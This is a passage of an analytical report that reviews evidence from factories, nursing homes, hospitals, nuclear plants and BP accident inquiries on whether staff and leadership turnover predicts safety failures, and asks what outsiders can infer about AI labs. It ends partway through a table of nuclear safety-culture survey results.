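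The researchers traced 45.7 million devices to the production line and week in which they were made, and checked which ones had needed repair or replacement over at least four years. Devices made in the week after payday were 10.2% more likely to fail than those made in the week before. Using only the part of turnover that payday explained, the researchers estimated that each additional percentage point in the weekly quit rate raised failures by 0.74% to 0.79%. Component quality and the lines' workloads did not explain the increase.

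The failures could hardly have caused the turnover, because the devices had not yet reached the shops when the workers quit. It also seems unlikely that the workers quit because they foresaw the failures, since the manufacturer watched quality closely and had not noticed the pattern itself.

Payday might affect quality in other ways, for example by making the workers who stayed less careful. Moon and colleagues therefore also looked at the other weeks of the month, and compared different lines within the same week. The lines that lost more workers still made more devices that later failed. The estimated effect was smaller, at 0.21% to 0.44% per percentage point, so something else about payday may explain part of the original result.

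All these devices had passed the factory's tests. Workers placed each unit in a machine that signalled pass or fail, so inexperienced inspectors could not have let bad units through. Moon and colleagues think the faults were too slight for the machines to detect, such as soldering that held at first but gave way after the owner dropped the phone a few times. If they are right, good test results may not show that losing staff has done no harm.

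*The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* covers only one product at one site. The manufacturer kept the true failure rate secret, so outsiders can't work out how many extra devices failed, but the number must have been large, since the journal version puts the associated costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

In most of these studies, more turnover was followed by more harm, but the effects were generally small. Even when the number of workers quitting more than tripled, phones became only about a tenth more likely to fail. The larger figures for truck drivers come from the study with the weakest evidence on whether the job changes or the crashes came first.

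The factory and the July changeover come close to isolating the effect of lost knowledge, because people left after payday or at the end of their training, not in protest. The factory results are fairly good evidence that lost knowledge does harm, but the July results are weak evidence, at least for deaths. Losing experienced people probably does some harm in itself, though good supervision and written procedures probably limit it.

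Researchers could detect such small effects only because the work repeats so often. An AI lab releases only a few major models a year. If losing staff raised the chance of a serious lapse from 10% to 11% per release, about the same relative increase as at the phone factory, an outsider would have to observe roughly 15,000 releases with normal staffing and another 15,000 after departures to detect it reliably. Even if the effect were real, nobody would ever find it in the labs' own records.

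Some AI safety researchers may also be harder to replace than nurses. When a nurse leaves, a hospital can hire another with much the same training. But a researcher who designed a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities may be one of three people who fully understand the test, so losing that person could matter much more than losing one nurse among 1,700.

However, research on groups gives mixed evidence on whether turnover does more harm to complicated work. Huckman and Barro describe an experiment by Argote and colleagues in which turnover hurt groups less on complex tasks that needed innovation than on simple ones. Newcomers can bring ideas, and old knowledge may go out of date anyway. In other research they describe, turnover did little harm where tasks were standardised enough for new workers to learn them easily. Huckman and Barro infer that tasks needing moderate innovation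 may be the most vulnerable.

A lab does all of these kinds of work. Running a standard set of tests before a launch is fairly close to factory work, and inventing a new way to control a model is at the other extreme. Much safety work is probably in between, such as adapting last year's tests to a new model or deciding whether a strange result justifies delaying a launch. If Huckman and Barro are right, a lab should worry most about losing the people who do this in-between work.

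The harms in these studies also differ from the rare, large failures that people fear most from AI. Hospital deaths, truck crashes and broken phones are common enough to count, and they mostly happen one at a time. None of the studies measured the kind of large failure that BP's injury figures didn't predict.

An outsider who hears that resignations across a lab have risen by a few percentage points should therefore change their estimate of its safety very little. These studies are less helpful when a safety team of 20 loses five people in a month. That is a quarter of the team, whereas the typical swing among English nurses was about 1% of the staff, and the effect may not grow in proportion, since it levelled off in trucking.

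## Does losing leaders come before worse safety?

Losing a leader might do more harm than the studies of ordinary staff suggest. A hospital that loses a few nurses has hundreds of others, but it has only one chief executive, and leaders set the budgets and priorities that shape everyone else's work. Losing a leader might also do less harm, because the people who do the dangerous work are still there.

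To test whether safety gets worse after leaders leave, researchers need hundreds of organisations with the same leadership posts. American nursing homes suit this well because there are about 15,000 of them, inspectors visit regularly, and each has two leaders with different jobs. The administrator runs the business side, including money, personnel and complaints. The director of nursing, who must be a registered nurse, is in charge of care and hires, trains and supervises the nursing staff. Comparing homes that lose an administrator with homes that lose a director of nursing should show whether it matters which leader leaves.

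### Two leaders in the same nursing home

*Associations between nursing home leadership turnover and resident satisfaction* (Kwon and Bowblis, 2026) covers 752 homes in Ohio. Each home had reported how many people held the two posts between 2015 and 2017. In late 2017, interviewers working for the state asked residents up to 44 questions, such as whether they had enough privacy and whether staff did things the way they wanted. A home's score was the percentage of favourable answers. The average score was 76.5, and most homes were within about six points of it.

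The table compares homes that changed a leader with homes that kept the same one, adjusting for size, ownership, staffing, residents' health and other differences. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Changes in three years | Director of nursing | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.47 points lower (1.37 lower to 0.43 higher) | 0.39 points higher (0.53 lower to 1.31 higher) |
| Two or more | 1.14 points lower (2.10 lower to 0.18 lower) | 0.33 points higher (0.63 lower to 1.29 higher) |

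Only repeated changes of nursing director were clearly linked to the overall score. The gap was small, at 1.14 points, or about one more unfavourable answer for every two people interviewed. The gap was larger, at 1.80 points, for questions about caregivers, which makes sense because the director of nursing supervises most of them.

Kwon and Bowblis conclude that a single change of nursing director may do no harm, but their figures are equally consistent with every change doing a little harm. One change went with a drop of about half a point and two or more with a drop of about one point, and the study was too small to distinguish half a point from zero. On the caregiver questions, a single change went with a drop of 1.01 points, which just missed statistical significance. Repeated changes are a stronger warning than one change, but the study is not good evidence that the first departure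 is harmless.

Changes of administrator had no overall link with satisfaction. They were associated with higher scores in two of the survey's seven parts, and Kwon and Bowblis suggest that a new administrator may bring fresh attention to the building and services. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, because the study made 32 comparisons and one or two should look significant by luck. The two favourable results also have little in common, since one appeared only after a single change and the other only after two or more.

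The study compared different homes at one point in time, so it can't show whether departures made residents unhappy or whether unhappy homes drove their directors away. It may also understate the harm, because it adjusted for how many nurses and aides had stayed. If a director's departure leads nurses to quit, some of the resulting harm would count as an effect of nurse turnover. The study also measured satisfaction, not safety, and residents can like their rooms and carers even if the home often gives them the wrong medicine.

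Even if the link is real, an outsider can't learn much about a particular home from a change of director, because so many homes have one. Over the three years, 68% of the Ohio homes changed their nursing director at least once and 64% changed their administrator, so an outsider who treated any change as a warning would have suspected about two-thirds of the state's homes. Counting only repeated changes lowers that share to 36%, but they still don't separate good homes from bad ones very well. If 25 in 100 homes with a stable director had scores low enough to cause concern, a drop of 1.14 points would raise that to only about 32 in 100 among homes with repeated changes.

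### Ratings and inspections

Inspection findings reflect safety more directly than satisfaction does. *Nursing Home Leadership Turnover and Its Association With Star Ratings and Consumer Satisfaction* (Kwon, Bowblis and colleagues, 2025) compared leadership turnover at Ohio nursing homes with federal star ratings, which depend partly on inspections. Turnover among nursing directors was associated with worse results on every rating, by 2.9 to 11.5 percentage points. Turnover among administrators was associated with worse overall and inspection ratings, but these associations weakened when the researchers accounted for turnover among nursing directors.

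This may explain why older research seems to disagree with the Ohio satisfaction study. Kwon and Bowblis cite several earlier papers that linked administrator turnover with more failures at inspection, lower ratings and more departures among nursing assistants. Homes that lose one leader probably often lose the other, so a study that counts only administrators will attribute to their turnover some of the effect of losing nursing directors. Administrators' departures may also prompt nursing directors to leave. In that case, adjusting for nursing directors' departures would understate the harm done by losing administrators.

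The agreement among the Ohio studies is weaker evidence because both papers use the state's 2017 survey of residents, as does at least one of the earlier studies that Kwon and Bowblis cite in support. A mistake or an unusual year in that survey would affect all of them. In Minnesota, which has its own survey, administrator turnover was not linked to overall quality of life but was linked to worse scores for residents' mood, according to Kwon and Bowblis.

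Abt Global's *Association Between Staff Turnover and Nursing Home Quality* uses national payroll records to cover far more homes, 13,631 in all. Homes lost an average of one administrator in a year, but about half lost none, so the other half averaged about two. Higher turnover consistently went with lower quality. But it was also more common in for-profit and larger homes, so the type of home may explain some of the link.

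Shen, McGarry and Gandhi (2023) dealt with this problem in *Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* by using fixed effects to compare each home with itself over time. They had 1.45 million weekly records from 13,826 homes between April 2017 and December 2019. They measured turnover as the share of hours worked by people hired in the previous 90 days, which in an average week was 15.0% for nursing staff and 11.6% for administrators.

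When the share of new nursing staff was 10 percentage points higher in the two weeks before an inspection, inspectors issued 0.24 more citations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.40), an increase of about 4% over the average of 5.98. Citations are for breaking the rules, so they are a fairly close match for safety lapses. Measures of residents' health were also slightly worse. The calculation held administrator turnover and total staffing constant, so neither a new administrator nor a shortage of nurses explains the result.

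A simple correlation could understate the true effect of turnover. *The impact of nurse turnover on quality of care and mortality in nursing homes* used evidence from the Great Recession in California to estimate that a 10-percentage-point increase in nurse turnover led to 1.8 more citations per annual inspection, a 16.5% increase. A simpler analysis of the same homes, which ignored the possibility that turnover and quality affect each other or have a common cause, estimated an increase of only 1%.

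Turnover rates calculated from payroll records also depend heavily on how researchers count. Abt Global put annual turnover among nursing staff at about 46%. *High Nursing Staff Turnover In Nursing Homes Offers Important Quality Information* (Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski, 2021) used records from the same federal system and got an average of 128%, because it measured the share of nursing hours that turned over. *Examining the Director of Nursing Role in Long-Term Care* reviews research with estimates of annual turnover among directors of nursing that range from 24% to 147%. Turnover figures from two AI labs are comparable only if both use the same formula.

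### Ward managers and hospital chief executives

Nurse managers, who run individual hospital units, are closer to patients than a director of nursing. Warshawsky, Rayens and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of nurse manager turnover on patient fall and pressure ulcer rates*, followed 23 units in two hospitals. Where the manager had changed, patients had about three times the odds of developing pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying too long in one position (odds ratio 3.16, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 6.70). The study linked falls only to the type of unit, not to a change of manager.

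Pressure ulcers are injuries, and good nursing prevents many of them, so they are more relevant to safety than a satisfaction score. But with only 23 units, a few badly run wards could produce most of the effect. Warshawsky and colleagues also call the earlier research on nurse managers and patient outcomes inconsistent.

The best evidence about chief executives, at the other end of the hierarchy, is less alarming. In *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019) used chief executives' moves between English NHS hospitals to separate their contribution from the hospital's. Suppose a chief executive moves from a hospital with few infections to one with many. If the chief executive was the reason for the first hospital's good record, infections should fall at the second. If infections don't fall, the first hospital probably had other advantages.

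The researchers examined about 1,500 directors at 174 hospitals between 2000 and 2014. Lasting differences between directors explained 1% to 9% of the variation in hospital results, depending on the measure, while lasting differences between hospitals explained 22% to 74%. Chief executives had no more influence than other directors. The measure most relevant to safety was the rate of infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics and spreads in hospitals. Differences between directors explained 9% of the variation in that rate, and differences between hospitals explained 22%.

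A chief executive's record on MRSA at one hospital barely predicted their record at the next, with a correlation of 0.04. For all directors together, the correlation was 0.14, weak but statistically significant. Janke and colleagues trace that result to finance and nursing directors. As in the Ohio nursing homes, the head of nursing seems to have mattered more than the head of the organisation.

Hospital boards paid directors as if it mattered a great deal who held the job. Differences between directors explained 38% of the variation in their pay, and directors who earned more at one hospital tended to earn more at the next. But higher pay was not associated with better results. An AI lab's investors may likewise be alarmed to lose a highly paid executive who had little influence on safety.

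These results don't prove that losing a chief executive is harmless. Janke and colleagues asked whether some leaders get better results than others, not whether handovers are dangerous. If every handover caused six bad months, the study could easily miss it because it left out directors' records for years when they served only part of the year. It also left out medical directors, because their pay is mostly for clinical work, although they may have more influence on patient safety than anyone else on the board.

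Short tenures could also explain why leaders seemed to matter so little. Directors stayed at a hospital for 3.7 years on average, which may be too short to change a large organisation. Directors who stayed longer tended to run hospitals with healthier finances, shorter waiting times and happier staff, but not clearly lower MRSA rates. Good performance may have led to the longer tenures, since a board has little reason to replace anyone when its hospital does well. Missing government targets could put chief executives at risk of dismissal, and Townend (2020), in a doctoral thesis on NHS chief executives, found that a hospital's performance was important in determining how long they stayed and where they went next.

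Hospitals can also become much safer while their leaders change often. In a typical year, between 12% and 25% of these hospitals changed their chief executive, and at least half changed one of their main directors. Over the same period, MRSA rates fell from 15.8 per 10,000 bed days in 2001 to 2.55 in 2013. In 2004 the government set a target of halving MRSA bloodstream infections within four years. It is hard to know how much of the fall the target caused, but pressure on every hospital at once probably reduced infections more than any individual appointment did.

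Chief executives think their departures matter more than this. *Causes & Consequences of Health Care CEO Turnover in Australia* (Mathew, Liu and Khalil, 2024) reports interviews with 14 hospital chief executives about the consequences of turnover in their own post. It lists instability, cost and effects on patient care among those consequences. The chief executives know their hospitals well, but most people in any job would say that it matters who does it.

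A change of leader does sometimes make a difference. Janke and colleagues cite research on Chile, where a reform replaced many of the doctors running public hospitals with younger chief executives trained in management, and performance improved. The NHS, by contrast, mostly moved the same managers between hospitals. An outsider may therefore learn more from the successor's experience than from the departure.

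### How a chief executive affects injuries

Chief executives don't repair machines or lift patients, so any influence they have on safety must come mostly through other people. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr tested this idea between 2012 and 2014 by surveying 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline workers at 54 Canadian organisations in industries such as health care, manufacturing and construction. OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries* summarises their research.

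In the survey, supervisors were more likely to say that their organisation took safety seriously when senior managers said that the chief executive had made safety a priority for the top team. Workers under those supervisors reported more support for safety, and workers who felt well supported had fewer injuries. The researchers found no direct effect of the chief executive on injuries.

A chain like this should delay the effects of a departure. If a careful chief executive leaves in January, supervisors will probably still be enforcing the same rules in February, and the new leader's priorities may take months or years to reach them. Middle managers who stay can preserve old habits, good or bad, under a leader who doesn't share them. An outsider who looks for trouble in the first few weeks could wrongly conclude that the departure made no difference.

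The study has three limits as evidence about AI labs. Most of the organisations had signed a public charter committing their chief executives to safety, so the sample probably contained few leaders who didn't care about it. The researchers measured the influence of current leaders, not what happened when leaders left. The outcome they measured was injuries to individual workers, which turned out to be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident at BP's refineries.

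### A chemical plant after its manager left

Personal safety and process safety can diverge after a leader leaves, as happened at one American chemical plant. *A Case Study Demonstrating a Successful Plant Leadership Transition* (2020), a process safety conference paper, tracks the plant's public data on injuries and toxic releases over 19 years. For part of that time, the plant's manager faced severe pressure to cut costs and three rounds of layoffs, which reduced the workforce from 1,300 to 900. According to the paper, he never compromised the process safety programmes, and the plant's performance held up.

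After he left, the economy got worse and his successors made further cuts, including to essential maintenance on critical equipment. Injury rates stayed low because supervisors and shop-floor workers kept up the habits that prevent everyday accidents. But the amount of toxic material the plant released each year rose dramatically. The plant eventually had several serious releases, one of them fatal, and federal investigators found weaknesses in how it inspected and maintained its safeguards.

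This fits the Canadian research in one respect, since the lower levels of the organisation did preserve personal safety without the old manager. They couldn't preserve process safety in the same way, probably because a shift supervisor can insist on hard hats but needs someone with authority over the budget to approve replacing a corroded pipe.

The manager's departure can't be blamed for the whole decline, because the pressure on the plant increased after he left and he might have had to make the same cuts. The case may also have been chosen for its outcome, since the paper is about good leadership and a fatal release illustrates that more strikingly than a plant where the manager left and nothing happened. Still, the case suggests checking departures against public safety data. The plant's injury rate and release figures were both public, and someone who knew the manager had left and then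 saw releases rise would have had good reason to worry, though the departure alone would have been much weaker evidence.

### Which post matters at an AI lab

The nursing director in Ohio, the ward manager and the NHS nursing director all supervise the work that can directly hurt people. Turnover in these posts is more clearly linked to poor results than turnover among administrators or chief executives. At an AI lab, the nearest equivalents are probably the head of safety and the people who run tests before a release.

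But the comparison with a nursing home administrator could understate the importance of a lab's chief executive. An administrator rarely decides how a nurse treats a patient, while a lab's chief executive may personally decide whether to launch a model despite a worrying test result, and controls how much staff time and computing power the safety teams get. In that respect the chief executive is more like the manager of the chemical plant. The most important departure would be that of whoever could delay a launch.

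The Ohio results also support counting how often a post changes hands. Three heads of safety in three years should worry an outsider more than one departure after six years, partly because one person may leave for family reasons or a better offer. When several people in a row leave the same job, something is more likely to be wrong with the job, such as too little authority, although a rival's generous offers could also attract each of them. The evidence for this is still thin. It comes mainly from one state's nursing homes, and the difference between one change and several was too small to measure well.

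### Nuclear plants and the rarest accidents

None of the studies so far measured catastrophes. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, had a stronger reason than most to look for management problems that precede them, and it paid for research on the question in the 1980s and early 1990s. In interviews summarised by Marcus and colleagues, NRC staff listed low turnover among the signs of a well-run plant and called it essential to safety, but warned that it "cuts both ways". They also thought that management could deteriorate well before the safety indicators did.

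In 1986 the regulator tried out 17 possible indicators at 50 plants, partly by checking whether each indicator matched the regulator's own ratings of the plants. According to Marcus and colleagues, all of them appeared to correlate significantly with the ratings except staff vacancies and operators' experience, the two measures most like turnover. This is not strong evidence that vacancies are harmless, because the trial used only simple correlations and the ratings were partly a matter of judgement. It does show that a staffing measure can seem an obvious warning sign and still not correlate significantly with ratings when first tested.

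Another study that Marcus and colleagues describe measured how quickly and completely managers resolved safety issues that the regulator had raised. It found that plants with larger backlogs tended to have more forced shutdowns. A slow response to a known problem is more direct evidence of priorities than a vacancy is, but outsiders can rarely see it.

In *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992) used only publicly available data in their statistical models, which put them in much the same position as someone outside an AI lab. They tried to predict emergency shutdowns, safety system failures, radiation exposure and other indicators from a plant's finances, spending, violations and earlier results. The most consistent predictor was the plant's past performance on the same indicator. The models did not include changes of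 plant manager, so they can't show whether data on departures would have improved the predictions.

They also warned that patterns across all the plants could not predict when a particular plant would have problems. Outsiders who study a departure from OpenAI or Anthropic are trying to make that kind of prediction about a single lab, and they have far fewer organisations to learn from.

Later research did not settle the question. A review of safety culture for the NRC found that evidence linking management to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones, and that researchers had not yet identified reliable indicators.

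Even the nuclear studies counted shutdowns and equipment failures rather than disasters, which are too rare to compare between plants. Suppose a plant that rarely changes managers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and frequent changes double that chance. Researchers who watched 50 plants of each kind for 30 years would expect 0.15 accidents in the first group and 0.3 in the second. They would most likely see none, so they could not tell that half the plants were twice as dangerous.

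## What have accident inquiries said about management turnover?

People who think management turnover makes catastrophes more likely mostly rely on accident inquiries, because statistics can't settle the question. An inquiry works backwards from one disaster, using emails, budgets and witnesses that outsiders don't normally have access to. Inquiries into the BP disasters at the Texas City refinery in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 both criticised how the company handled changes of manager.

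### Nine months in the job

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, in 2007. According to the report, instruments were malfunctioning, no qualified supervisor was present, and occupied trailers were dangerously close to the unit. One of the four organisational causes the Board named was that BP had not effectively evaluated how major changes in organisation, personnel and policy would affect safety.

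The Baker Panel counted eight plant managers at Texas City in about six years, an average of nine months each. The Chemical Safety Board counted nine since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. The panel's six years run to the end of 2006, so some of the turnover it counted can't have contributed to the 2005 explosion.

It is also debatable who counted as the plant manager, because BP kept changing the job. The Chemical Safety Board describes the changes in order:

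- **1999:** BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled this structure and left much of the work to individual businesses and voluntary committees.
- **2001:** BP combined the refinery with four chemical plants. The refinery's head became director of the whole complex, and an operations manager took over the refinery. The process safety staff joined a department that served several sites, and no longer reported directly to the head of each one.
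- **2002:** BP replaced the director. The operations manager left later that year, and a successor with a different title took over.
- **2003–2004:** BP broke up the complex and put its director in charge of the refinery. The process safety staff moved again, to a new department with a new manager.

### How the changes weakened safety

In late 2004 the head of the refinery hired a consultancy, Telos, to assess the refinery's safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. It found that managers paid close attention to injuries because these counted for or against them while they were in the job. Saving money on maintenance was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". For example, a manager who expects to stay nine months can get credit for saving money by not replacing a pipe that will probably last two years, and a successor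 will have to deal with the leak.

The consultants also observed that safety programmes at Texas City lasted no longer than the leaders who started them. Workers at BP's Toledo refinery, which had five managers in the same six years, told the Baker Panel that each one had different priorities. Many saw Toledo as a training ground for managers, and morale suffered. The panel also pointed out that a new manager and the workforce need time to learn to trust each other, which matters if managers are to hear bad news.

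Responsibility for safety also became less clear. Companies that handle dangerous chemicals use a formal review, called management of change, before they alter equipment or procedures. BP's policy also required organisational changes to be managed safely, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the Texas City refinery generally discussed them only informally. Nobody had to establish, for example, whether the process safety staff would lose influence when they stopped reporting to the head of the refinery.

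The Baker Panel suggested that a site with both a strong safety culture and an effective management system might cope with some turnover among its managers. If either is missing, safety depends more on the abilities and even the personalities of individual managers, so losing one of them matters more. This is plausible, but it means outsiders would need to know how good the culture was before they could tell how much a departure mattered.

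### What turnover doesn't explain

Turnover was probably not the main reason for the explosion. The equipment involved was a known problem long before the management turnover began. The liquid escaped from a blowdown drum, an outdated device that released material into the open air instead of burning it safely in a flare. Attempts to remove such drums from the refinery dated back to 1991, well before BP owned it, and the Chemical Safety Board found that budget pressure had affected several decisions not to replace this one.

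In this case, a new leader helped to expose the danger, and the managers did not simply lose track of the warnings. The director who arrived in 2002 thought the refinery's infrastructure and equipment were "in complete decline" and ordered a study. It warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years, and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. The study also called for a further review of the processing units, where the explosion later happened, but BP never carried it out.

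The same director still seems to have been in charge in 2005. When BP's refining executives called for a 25% cut in that year's spending, the head of the refinery argued that it was too deep and got less than half of it restored. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion contained a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone" within 12 to 18 months. So the refinery's leaders knew the site was dangerous, though they concentrated too much on workers' behaviour and injury rates. Keeping the same manager for longer would not by itself have provided the money for repairs.

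The share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager attributed the fall to a change in 2003, when the company stopped counting these tasks in its bonus calculations. An outsider who knew only about the turnover could easily have blamed that instead, since new managers might be expected to neglect their predecessors' unfinished work.

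### Two weeks before the blowout

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP had reorganised the team responsible for the well at the start of that month. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the engineers who planned a well and the staff who ran the drilling had previously reported to the same manager. The reorganisation gave them separate chains of command, and the lowest-ranking person in charge of both was now the head of drilling for the whole Gulf.

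In the reorganisation, David Sims, who had led the engineers, became the boss of his former peer John Guide, who led operations. Sims's replacement had not worked on Macondo before March. Bromwich (2011), then head of the federal offshore safety bureau, told Congress in *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* that the reorganisation had changed the roles of at least nine people with responsibilities for the well.

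Guide told BP's investigators that decisions had been easier and faster under the old structure. On 17 April, three days before the blowout, he complained to Sims about the separation of engineering and operations and asked, "What is my authority?" One of the engineers later told BP he had no idea who was accountable for compliance with the company's drilling safety standards.

It is less clear that this confusion caused the blowout. Sims and Guide were already arguing in March, before the reorganisation. The best chance to prevent the disaster came on 20 April, the day of the blowout, when a test showed that the cement at the bottom of the well had not sealed it. BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings. Sims and the head of Gulf drilling were visiting the rig, but the supervisors didn't ask either for a second opinion. The National Commission's lawyers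 blamed BP for having no clear rule about when to seek help. The lack of a rule could have been just as harmful under the old structure, and the lawyers declined to judge whether the new structure was better or worse.

After Deepwater Horizon, as after Texas City, BP was criticized for how it made personnel changes. Federal investigators listed BP's failure to "document, evaluate, approve, and communicate" changes in personnel and operations among the contributing causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011). Yet the Baker Panel had praised BP in 2007 for starting to use formal reviews before it replaced refinery managers. BP seems to have learned this lesson in its refineries without applying it well in its drilling operations.

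The main management changes at Macondo were promotions and transfers within BP. Someone who tracked only departures from the company would have missed them, even though they affected who could make decisions about a dangerous well.

### Bhopal

Accounts of the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which caused several thousand known deaths, also mention frequent changes of manager. Those changes would show only that turnover came before the leak. To show that turnover contributed, an investigator would need to trace what particular managers changed or neglected and how that affected the equipment that failed, and rule out other explanations such as spending cuts. Without such evidence, Bhopal adds little to the case against turnover.

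### A disaster under a long-serving leader

BP's chief executive, John Browne, is a partial counterexample. He had led the company since 1995, about ten years before the Texas City explosion. After several serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, he wrote to staff urging them to take safety seriously. British regulators concluded that BP lacked a strong, consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. The Chemical Safety Board notes that the Baker Panel later found "striking" similarities between the lessons of Grangemouth and those of Texas City. BP had failed to apply the lessons of Grangemouth even though its chief executive had not changed.

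The Baker Panel admitted it was judging in hindsight, but thought BP's refineries would probably have been safer if Browne had shown as much leadership on process safety as he had on climate change. His long tenure shows that a company can have stable top leadership and still neglect a hazard for years, particularly if its leader is focused on something else. It doesn't directly test whether stable plant managers prevent accidents, because Browne didn't manage the refineries day to day.

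### Why these cases predict so little

Accident inquiries can find out whether a manager left shortly before the accident, but they rarely check how many similar organisations lost a manager and had no accident. Without that comparison, turnover may be useless as a warning sign even if it is very common before accidents.

Suppose that 80% of sites with disasters had recently changed their manager. That sounds like a strong pattern, but suppose that 60% of all sites had done so too. Out of 10,000 sites, imagine that ten have a disaster in a given year:

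| | Sites | Disasters | Risk per 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change of manager | 6,000 | 8 | 1.3 |
| No recent change | 4,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All sites | 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 |

In this example, learning that a site has a new manager should raise an outsider's estimate of its disaster risk only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.3 in 1,000. A regulator who inspected every site with a new manager would visit 5,992 sites that were not going to have a disaster that year. Learning that a site has kept its manager is more informative, since it halves the estimated risk, but that risk was already low.

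It is realistic to expect management turnover at about 60% of sites. About two-thirds of Ohio's nursing homes changed their administrator or nursing director at least once in three years, and the Baker Panel found high turnover of managers at three of BP's five American refineries. Even if turnover had no effect on safety, there would have been a 60% chance that the refinery that exploded was one of those three.

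The panel examined all five refineries, which is unusual for an inquiry and allows a rough comparison. It asked workers whether management put a high priority on process safety "through actions and not just empty slogans". The table shows how many operators, the workers who run the equipment, disagreed.

| Refinery | Plant managers in six years | Average time in post | Operators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
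| Texas City | 8 | 9 months | 29% |
| Toledo | 5 | 14 months | 54% |
| Whiting | 4 | 18 months | 16% |
| Carson | Not listed as high | – | 17% |
| Cherry Point | Not listed as high | – | 12% |

The two refineries that had gone through the most managers had the worst results, which fits the theory that turnover damages safety culture. But Toledo's operators were much more critical than Texas City's, even though Toledo had gone through fewer managers, and Whiting did about as well as Carson. The panel also believed that the good cultures at Carson and Cherry Point largely dated from before BP bought them, so low turnover under BP may not explain them. And the survey was done after the explosion, which could have changed both how Texas City treated safety and how its workers answered.

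No similar comparison is possible for Macondo. BP reorganised its whole exploration unit in the Gulf, but the National Commission's lawyers limited their findings about management to one well. Teams on other wells may have been just as confused about their authority and drilled safely anyway.

Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators read the evidence. Guide's question about his authority seems ominous because people died three days later. In most companies, the same question two weeks after a reorganisation would be an ordinary complaint, and nobody would publish it. Investigators with thousands of documents can nearly always find some sign of trouble, and if managers have recently changed, the change is a tempting explanation.

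The Telos findings are better evidence in this respect, because hindsight could not have shaped them. Weeks before the explosion, the consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" over so short a period, and that this made safety very difficult to manage. But their memo is famous only because of the explosion, and consultants may have given similar warnings to many companies that never had a major accident.

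### What inquiries are good for

Inquiries can explain how turnover does harm, which statistical studies can rarely do. The nursing home studies, for example, don't show what went wrong inside any particular home. At Texas City, investigators found that managers were postponing costs, that safety programmes kept ending and that the process safety staff had lost their direct line to the head of the refinery. These problems have different remedies, and keeping managers in their jobs longer would help mainly with the first two.

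This gives outsiders better questions to ask when an AI lab changes its leaders. After OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026, for example, they could have asked whether the safety teams' new boss could delay a launch and who had taken over any unfinished safety work. A lab could answer both questions without revealing why any particular person left.

A lab could also say whether it had assessed the risks of a reorganisation beforehand. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted American regulators to require such assessments from refineries and chemical plants for mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts. A written assessment wouldn't prove that a change was safe, since people at Texas City habitually filled in safety forms without doing the work. But if a lab had never considered how a reorganisation would affect its safety teams, that would be a more specific reason for concern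 than one leader's departure.

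## Do staff reports predict safety better than departures do?

Texas City's workers told the Telos consultants far more about the refinery than anyone could have learned by counting changes of manager, but that was one survey at one site. A fairer test is to survey staff at many sites, good and bad, and see whether the sites with the worst answers have the most trouble.

### Nuclear plant workers

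Researchers have come closest to this test in American nuclear power. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a 2010 survey of 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. The survey went to 6,333 people, about 100 from each site, picked at random from staff lists. Of these, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers.

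Respondents rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers sorted 60 statements into nine factors: management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, priority given to safety, and training quality. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next.

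In the table, a negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. Asterisks mark the statistically significant results.

| Measure of performance | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
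| Findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses the site was slow to fix | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workers' accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

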